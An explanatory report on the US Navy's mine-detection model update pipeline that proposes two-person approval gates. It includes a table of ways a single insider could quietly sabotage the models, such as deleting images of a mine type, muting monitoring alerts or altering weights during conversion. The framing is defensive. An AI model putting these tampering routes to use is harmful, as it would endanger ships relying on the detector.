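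The models need frequent updates because the seabed and the mines vary from place to place. Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* says retraining now takes six days, down from 12 months, and deployment takes six days, down from six months. The company elsewhere describes a "6 day cycle", so a complete update probably takes between six and twelve days. During a military exercise in 2023, the Navy collected new sensor data, trained new models on it and sent them to the operators.

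The Navy has since expanded the program. It awarded Domino $16.5 million in 2025 (Axios, *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push*, 2025). In April 2026, while it was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, it awarded the company a contract worth up to $99.7 million (Stone, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino*, 2026).

Three contractor teams work on one platform in a government cloud, within set limits on what each may access. This is a good basis for enforced approval, because the Navy can put the gate on one platform instead of three different clusters. The companies' case studies describe monitoring and governance, but not how many people must approve a new model. The approvals below are therefore hypothetical and show what a six-day cycle could look like with the gates described so far.

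1. *Day 1, data.* Vehicles return with images of an unfamiliar mine. Specialists label them, and two of three data officers sign the new dataset.
2. *Day 1, code.* A second engineer reviews any change to the training code or the data filters.
3. *Day 2, training.* Two approvers with different roles sign the run manifest. The cluster trains the model for two days and signs a record that links the new weights to the manifest.
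4. *Day 6, release.* Two officers read the test results and sign the weights. The vehicles check both signatures before they load the model.

One person could still affect the result in several ways. The delays in this table are rough guesses for a team whose approvers are on duty.

| Change one person could make alone | Added gate | Delay per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the images that show one type of mine | Vehicles sign a list of all recordings, and a second officer approves omissions | 3 hours |
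| Silence the alerts about a failing model | Two-person review of the monitoring settings | None, since they rarely change |
| Report only the best test results | A signed test plan and a testing service | 1 hour |
| Alter the model while converting it for the vehicle | A signed conversion service, then tests of the converted file | 12 hours |
| Raise the score needed to report a mine | The vehicle accepts only thresholds from the signed release | 1 hour |
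| Change the shared platform as its administrator | Two-person approval for administrator access | None, except during repairs |
| Leave some vehicles on the old model | Vehicles report their version, and a second officer checks the list | 1 hour |

The first gap is that the data officers see only the dataset they are given. If an engineer has removed every image of the new mine, the remaining files are still genuine and the signatures are still valid, but the model never learns to recognize the mine.

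The monitoring tool can also influence training. Its alerts and error analysis show developers where a model is failing and guide the next update, according to Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*. Someone who turns the alerts down could delay retraining for months without changing the model or its data.

AMMO includes a conversion step. Domino's platform exports models to other formats for use on the vehicles, and Latent AI's *Faster Threat Detection* describes software that prepares models for the vehicles and delivers updates over the air. Most of the 12 hours in the table would be machine time for testing. If the Navy ran its main tests on the converted file from the start, it could avoid much of the extra delay.

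Together the new gates add about 18 hours, or 12.5% of a six-day cycle. The Navy will notice the delay, because its July 2026 data and AI strategy measures success by "Mean Time to Effect", the time it takes to turn sensor data into a military result, as Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) explains. The extra time seems justified for a model that decides whether a ship can safely pass, and six days and 18 hours is still a small fraction of the months that an update used to take.

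This could change if the cycle becomes much shorter. With a one-day cycle, the same 18 hours would add 75% to the total time, and commanders would have good reason to demand exceptions. The Navy would then have to approve more in advance, by signing the conversion service, the test plan and a range of thresholds before the vehicles leave port. Officers could use the remaining time to check the new images and the finished model.
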